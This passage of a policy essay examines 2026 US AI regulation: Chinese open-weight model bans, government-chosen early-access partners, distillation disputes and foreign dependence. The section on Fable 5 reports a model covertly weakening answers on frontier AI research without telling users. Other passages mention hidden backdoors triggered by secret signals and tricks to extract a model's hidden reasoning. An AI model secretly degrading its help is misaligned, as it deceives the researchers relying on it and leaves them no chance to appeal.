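
The exemptions Amodei describes would spare most start-ups this expense. But if an exemption depended on a model's ability, a start-up would lose it when its model became good enough to compete with Anthropic's, which is also when the model might become dangerous. Raising the threshold would leave dangerous models untested. A government could instead pay for the tests, or charge developers according to their revenue, and hold every capable model to the same standard.

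### Bans on Chinese open-weight models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so banning them would also remove much of the competition that closed American models face. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials considered ways to discourage its use without banning it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) mentions regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as options. Sharma also mentions a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

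Another option was to put more Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods and technology to organisations on this list. Adding more laboratories might achieve less than supporters expect. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already listed, yet Epoch AI's team had no trouble paying for access to its GLM 5.3 model.

By late November, the government had not adopted a general ban. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

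| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence law of December 2025 | DeepSeek models on Pentagon systems | Enacted |
| Further Entity List designations | American exports to more Chinese laboratories | Considered; none over distillation by mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Pentagon use of models from ten or more Chinese companies, and of models derived from them | Proposed |
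| Public disclosure | Companies would state on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| House committees' report | Federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Recommended on 20 November |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the two bills. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

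The disclosure plan is the mildest of the proposals. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers and kept the data separate. Reuters had also found that the government was using an Alibaba model on a website for searching proposed regulations.

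Running a Chinese model in America keeps the data away from China but does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal can trigger. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that people who have a model's weights still cannot prove that it has no backdoor. The firm does not allege that any Chinese model has one, and it considers the risk acceptable for many consumer products but not for defence or critical infrastructure. That is a good reason for a narrow purchasing ban, regardless of which firms profit from it.

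The purchasing bills would also affect competition among American companies. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. The Senate's clause on derived models could stop the Pentagon from buying such a product, while a rival that used an expensive American model would still be able to sell to it. Zhou expects some contractors to avoid Chinese models altogether as a precaution.

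The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China want to act before Chinese models become hard to remove. Their committees' joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The committees argue that models are harder to trace because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their proposals, including an American open-weight initiative and an inventory of the AI inside each product.

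The committees also found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. If the government banned Chinese models before one existed, many customers would have to buy closed American models, which can cost far more for routine work. Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the report, giving customers a better American option, though it is still well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

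Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays CNBC's warning that the June limits on Anthropic and OpenAI might help their Chinese rivals.

### Early access and unpublished criteria

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, to about 20 government-approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

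The safety case for giving large organisations early access is fairly good, because a cloud company or browser maker that repairs a flaw may protect millions of people. But GPT-5.6 was useful for much more than security, so a bank that received it early could also develop software faster than a competitor that had to wait. The government cleared a broad launch after 12 days, which limited this advantage. The first partners for Mythos Preview had a longer lead, with about two months before the public could use Fable 5.

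Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners and often included major business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. The government then began choosing more of the partners, though a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Whoever chooses may be tempted to play favourites, whether with a developer's best customers or an administration's political friends. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies seeking trusted-partner status in September had no clear explanation of how to get it.

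Smaller laboratories had a similar complaint about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies attended the August briefing. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, were at the White House meeting, so a company's size seems to have mattered at least as much as its openness.

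Developers who were not part of the discussions disagreed about whether excluding open models from review helped or hurt them. Avoiding review could help a company trying to catch up, but customers might prefer a closed model that looked "government-approved". Some companies working with open weights also did not know whether they could submit a model at all.

A company that knows the review criteria can build the secure facility it needs and plan its launch around the review, while a rival that doesn't may spend money on the wrong preparations or have to delay a release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the government to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable rules, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears a licensing regime, criticised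 the secrecy.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it began enforcing this ban inside the model. If the system detected a request about frontier model development, it made the answer less useful without telling the user.

Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The targets included systems for the first stage of training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals as it worked, or change its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. By contrast, requests about cybersecurity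 or biology went to a weaker model, and users saw a notice.

Anthropic said the limits were meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

These figures show that most customers would lose nothing, but they give little indication of how much the others would lose. If 0.1% of organisations received all the weakened answers and sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude more than average, so the true share may be lower, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

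Researchers objected within hours. Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He accepted Anthropic's right to impose visible safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and asked why those on AI research were not visible too. He saw the hidden safeguards as a way of protecting the company's lead.

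*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports other reactions. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the limits would hold back medicine. Anthropic had not targeted medical research, but a team training a large medical model might need help with the same infrastructure.

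Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis said Claude Fable 5 had weakened its work on running AI models efficiently on chips.

Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company kept the restriction but used a classifier to make it visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system. Lambert welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

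Secrecy had one possible safety benefit, since someone evading the rules can respond to a visible notice by rewording the request or trying another model. But honest researchers lost that chance too. A scientist whose experiment failed because of the model's deliberately poor advice could have blamed the idea instead. Nobody could have appealed against a mistaken block they did not know about.

The visible version still has the competitive problem Howard identified. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, Anthropic's own use of it is dangerous too. A government rule on such research would be more credible if it also covered the company's internal work.

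### Distillation: theft or learning?

Anthropic also wants to stop competitors from training on its models' answers. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest such operation it knew of. The House committees write that federal investigations have confirmed that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

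American officials call this theft. The July openness letter, whose signatories include Microsoft, describes distillation as a common technique in "a long tradition of learning from" existing technology. It accepts that unlawful extraction is a problem but calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against it. Amodei agrees on that point. The disagreement is mostly about which conduct counts as extraction and how severely governments should respond.

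Masnick goes further and argues that distillation is learning from observed results, just as training on books is. He thinks Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, since it downloaded pirated books and paid authors a large settlement. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it does not settle whether someone may open thousands of accounts under false names, because the way a person gains access to material can be wrong even if learning from it is not.

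Masnick also doubts the claim that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5. The timing supports his doubt, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models, but a regulator considering sanctions would need evidence of that.

Lambert has little sympathy for American companies that seek government action against Chinese customers who pay for answers, even if the terms of service forbid it. He thinks tricking a model into outputting its normally hidden reasoning steps is a more serious problem. Those steps are especially valuable for training another model.

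A rule could penalise fraudulent accounts, stolen credentials and attempts to get around technical protections. If a paying customer used ordinary answers to train a competing model, the rule would leave that to a contract dispute. It would not restrict researchers who distil a model with permission or use its published answers. Investigators could base a case on account and payment records. Similar answers from two models would be weak evidence, because both may have learned from the same public text.

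A broader rule might restrict models that were trained independently. Axios reports the fear that treating distillation as theft could have this effect on open-weight models. The Senate's clause on derived models has this problem. It covers models substantially distilled from a restricted one, so an American company might have to prove where millions of training examples came from.

Developers can also defend themselves. Zhou describes measures Anthropic reported in October that stop users from editing conversation history to extract reasoning and that detect attempts to copy abilities in bulk. Anthropic said these measures had cut the reasoning users could extract by 90% to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the detector. If that rate applies to accounts, the detector could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million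 honest ones.

Sacks suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to intervene. They have drawbacks, including lost revenue and disruption for some legitimate users, but a company that bears these drawbacks itself has a reason to keep them reasonable. Under a government ban, Anthropic would get the protection while other companies lost the use of the banned models.

### Others also profit from the rules they prefer

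The companies that oppose restrictions have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Zhou reports that it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-model developer. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting models that others paid to train. Sharma notes that Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud, and that Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3.

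Reflection AI signed the July letter and would benefit from the computing and shared training resources that the signatories want policymakers to support. Sequoia, which invests in technology companies, wants a legal way for American firms to turn frontier abilities into cheaper models they can own.

Amodei may be right about biological weapons and Nvidia about competition, but each has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to ask for evidence that someone without the same interest can check. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". His claim, unlike a chipmaker's forecast, can be partly tested against Dong and colleagues' figures on the use of open weights.

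### Countries that depend on foreign models

Foreign governments have little influence over these rules, but the rules affect their hospitals and companies. After the June order cut off access to Fable 5, the British government began assessing the harm that losing American frontier models would cause, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. The government feared lower productivity and weaker protection against cyberattacks. Britain is also putting £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware and £500 million into a fund for domestic AI.

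Open weights protect a country against that kind of sudden cutoff, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but they do not guarantee access to the next model. Sharma argues that this creates dependence, because a country that builds its services on one family of models has to return to the same supplier for improvements. The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on its laboratories' most advanced weights.

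A country may also depend on a foreign supplier for chips and cloud services. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia still faced a dispute over the hardware even though the weights were free to download.

Some developers in Southeast Asia reduce the risk by building regional models on both American and Chinese ones. This works only while they can afford to switch between the two. Banning Chinese models would remove one of the two suppliers, and sudden limits on American models make the other less reliable. American open-weight models would give these countries another choice, particularly if they came with affordable computing power.

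### Designs that reduce the advantage

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. Applying the same capability threshold to open and closed models would do this. Open models might still fail to meet the requirements more often, because users can remove their safeguards. But a rule that disadvantages them because of a difference in risk is easier to defend than one that names a business model or a country.

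Governments could reduce the advantage of early access by publishing the criteria for trusted partners and letting an outside body choose them. The body should have no model to sell, and could select organisations by how many people depend on their software. A volunteer project might then rank above a large bank. Partners could also agree to use the model only for defensive security work until its general release, so that early access doesn't give them a commercial head start.

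Restrictions on customers should at least be visible. A regulator could require a company to disclose when it weakens an answer. Customers could then compare the limits before they choose a model, and developers could still protect their business.

AI laboratories want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. It would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions. Anthropic has a practical reason to want its competitors to adopt similar defences, since people copying its model can otherwise switch to a less protected one. But an agreement between competitors about which customers to refuse could also keep out legitimate rivals.

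In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that laboratories receive the safe harbour in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Customers could then plan around American releases, and competition between hosting companies would push prices towards the cost of computing.

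The schedule could pressure evaluators to pass a model before they finish testing it, so the law would have to let them postpone a release without penalty. Laboratories might also refuse the trade, because they keep even their older models closed partly for fear of distillation, in which competitors train on a model's answers. Publishing the weights would give those competitors an unlimited supply.
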